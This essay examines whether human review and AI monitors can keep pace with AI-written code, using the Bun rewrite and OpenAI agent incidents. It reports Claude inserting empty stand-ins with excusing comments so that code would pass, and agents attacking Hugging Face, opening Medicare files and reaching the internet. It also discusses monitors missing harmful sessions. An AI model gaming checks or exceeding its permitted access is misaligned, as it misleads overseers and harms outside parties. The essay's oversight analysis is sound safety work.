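Bun runs JavaScript programs, including Claude Code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The translation took 11 days, an average of about 48,700 original lines a day.

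Estimating how long a person would need to review code requires a realistic reading speed. In one organisation that *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes, peers inspected a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68 per cent of the defects. Developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14 per cent. Part of that gap may be because they were reading their own work, but speed matters too. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites code inspections in which the error detection rate fell from 3.7 per cent at 150 lines an hour to 0.8 per cent at 750.

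The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which is the amount a reviewer of the new version would have faced.

| What a person reads | At 200 lines an hour | At 700 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One day's share of the original (48,700 lines) | 243 hours | 70 hours |
| The whole original | 2,677 hours | 765 hours |
| All added lines | 5,046 hours | 1,442 hours |

Keeping up with 48,700 lines would take about 41 careful reviewers, each reading six hours a day. Reading all the added lines would take one person 841 working days, or nearly four people a year. Sumner estimates that three engineers could have done the translation by hand in about a year. By that estimate, careful reading would have taken more work than writing the code without AI.

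Sumner had one copy of Claude write each piece of code and at least two others look for faults, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasoning. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so he could use them to compare the new version's behaviour with the old. He confirmed that the tests were running, sampled the reviewers' work to see whether they caught discrepancies, and read a lot of the code himself. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of repairing each case. For example, Claude began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to excuse them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

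The new version passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. One arose because a step the program needed was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished program. A human reader might easily have missed this fault because the Zig and Rust lines look almost the same. Another left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. A comment beside the value described it as a stand-in, so someone with time to read that line would probably have caught the mistake.

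Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Claude model, so he has an interest in the project's success. But Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which is evidence that the product uses the new Bun. Claude Code ran the work that replaced the software it depends on, and its releases from 17 June use the replacement. This is self-modification only under a broad definition of the system, since Sumner started the work and decided to merge it.

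The project also had an unusual advantage because the old program defined what the new one should do. An edit meant to change how a drone recognises people has no such standard.

### Can tests replace reading?

The case for giving up human review starts with how little it achieves. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. It cites research at Microsoft that concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical sort and are valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

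The inspection figures partly rebut the criticism. Peers who read 200 lines an hour found most defects, so people can find faults when they have enough time. The criticism is fair when applied to hurried review, which is all most companies had time for even before AI multiplied the amount of code.

Flat revert rates seem to support the case more directly. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise when AI reviewers took over much of the work. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same place than a new feature. Both findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

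The stable revert rate is much weaker evidence that nobody needs to read the code. A stable rate still produces more reverts when output grows, and reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The company may also have given AI the safer changes. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which might mean that some check was working or that more of the proposals were poor.

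A revert rate also reflects only the faults that somebody notices. Knight Capital moved a piece of code in 2005, and the mistake did no visible harm until 2012. A revert rate measured over a few months would have counted that change as a success. He et al. accept that their measures can miss defects and maintenance problems, and they don't rule out a loss of quality.

Automated reviewers catch real faults. Anthropic calculated that a Claude review of every change would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That would have been useful, but the other two thirds would have got through, and an analysis of known incidents can't show how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged.

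If review is useful mainly because people learn how the code works, better bug-finding software can't replace it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to protect that knowledge. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could, work on it would stop until somebody understood it, and a team that failed repeatedly would temporarily lose its permission to release software.

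Audits avoid the throughput problem because they check only a sample of projects. If a company's staff don't understand 10 per cent of its projects, auditing 20 at random gives an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of those. But if the company has 1,000 projects, the same 20 audits have only a 2 per cent chance of including one particular dangerous project. Audits could therefore reveal that staff no longer understand many of the company's projects, but they can't replace a check on each change. They are also still only a proposal. And someone who can explain to an auditor how a change is meant to work may not know that it contains a fault.

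### Days and weeks to notice

Thomas Cao of Tufts University says in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that a good measure of oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. This delay is the first part of the latency test. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give an idea of how long it can last.

| Incident | What happened | When OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
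| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11 to 13 July | 20 July |
| An OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | 18 June | August |

OpenAI traced the first attack to its agents nine days after it began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew the cause. In the Medicare case the delay was at least six weeks. Neither incident depended on self-modification. The agents acted on other organisations' systems, and the delays would have been as long if the agents' own code had never changed.

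The guard at the depot noticed the danger within seconds but couldn't stop the drone in time. At OpenAI, almost all of the delay came before anyone reacted. OpenAI's ability to halt a research model within 35 seconds of a command is valuable, but cutting that to one second would not have changed either timeline.

Self-modification could lengthen such delays. To trace an action to its cause, investigators have to know which version of an agent took it. If the agent has since rewritten its tools several times, it may behave differently when they test it.

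### Models that watch other models

Another model can monitor an agent continuously and raise an alarm within seconds, which no human team could do for thousands of agents. Such monitoring addresses both tests if the model detects harm and people can deal with its alarms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and 1 per cent of the others. It therefore raises about 109 alarms, 9 of them real, and misses one harmful session. Examining each alarm for 10 minutes takes about 18 hours, or six hours each for three engineers, which is far less work than reading all 10,000 sessions. But engineers who find that 11 out of 12 alarms are false may start to dismiss them quickly.

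Monitors often read an agent's reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. Cao considers this crucial because agents can get around safeguards outside the model. The text can reveal an intention before the agent acts, which gives people more time to respond, but it is not always accurate. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that agents were confidently wrong about their own reasons roughly a tenth of the time.

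OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, became harder to monitor. A company has little incentive to exaggerate such a problem, so the statement is worth taking seriously, although it doesn't establish how many harmful actions a monitor would now miss. A monitor could miss many more of them without a noticeable drop in alarms. If the monitor in the example caught only 5 of the 10 harmful sessions, it would raise 105 alarms a day instead of 109. To detect this, the company would have to plant known harmful sessions among the real ones and count how many the monitor caught.

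Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company relying in production on methods designed to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. Ordinary AI reviewers are already widely used, as figures from He and colleagues show. These reviewers reduce how much people have to read, but the published evidence doesn't show that they close the gap.

### Stopping to catch up

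When oversight falls behind, a company can also stop the work. Cybernews reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the model weights and delayed the training runs concerned. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company was preparing to deploy, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI stopped again after the September incident in which a model in training reached the internet.

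These pauses counted as full control because they stopped the models from changing as well as from acting. They also worked without anyone needing to understand what the models had learned. But each came after an incident, and the company whose product was paused decided when to resume.

A pause gives reviewers time but doesn't make them faster. If the depot's drones stopped changing themselves, the engineer could clear her backlog, but once they resumed, it would build up again faster than she had cleared it. She would have to use the pause to set limits that make most reviews unnecessary, or to find a quicker way to notice harm. OpenAI used its September pause to strengthen its safeguards. The time it takes to discover the next incident will be a better test of those safeguards than the length of the pause.
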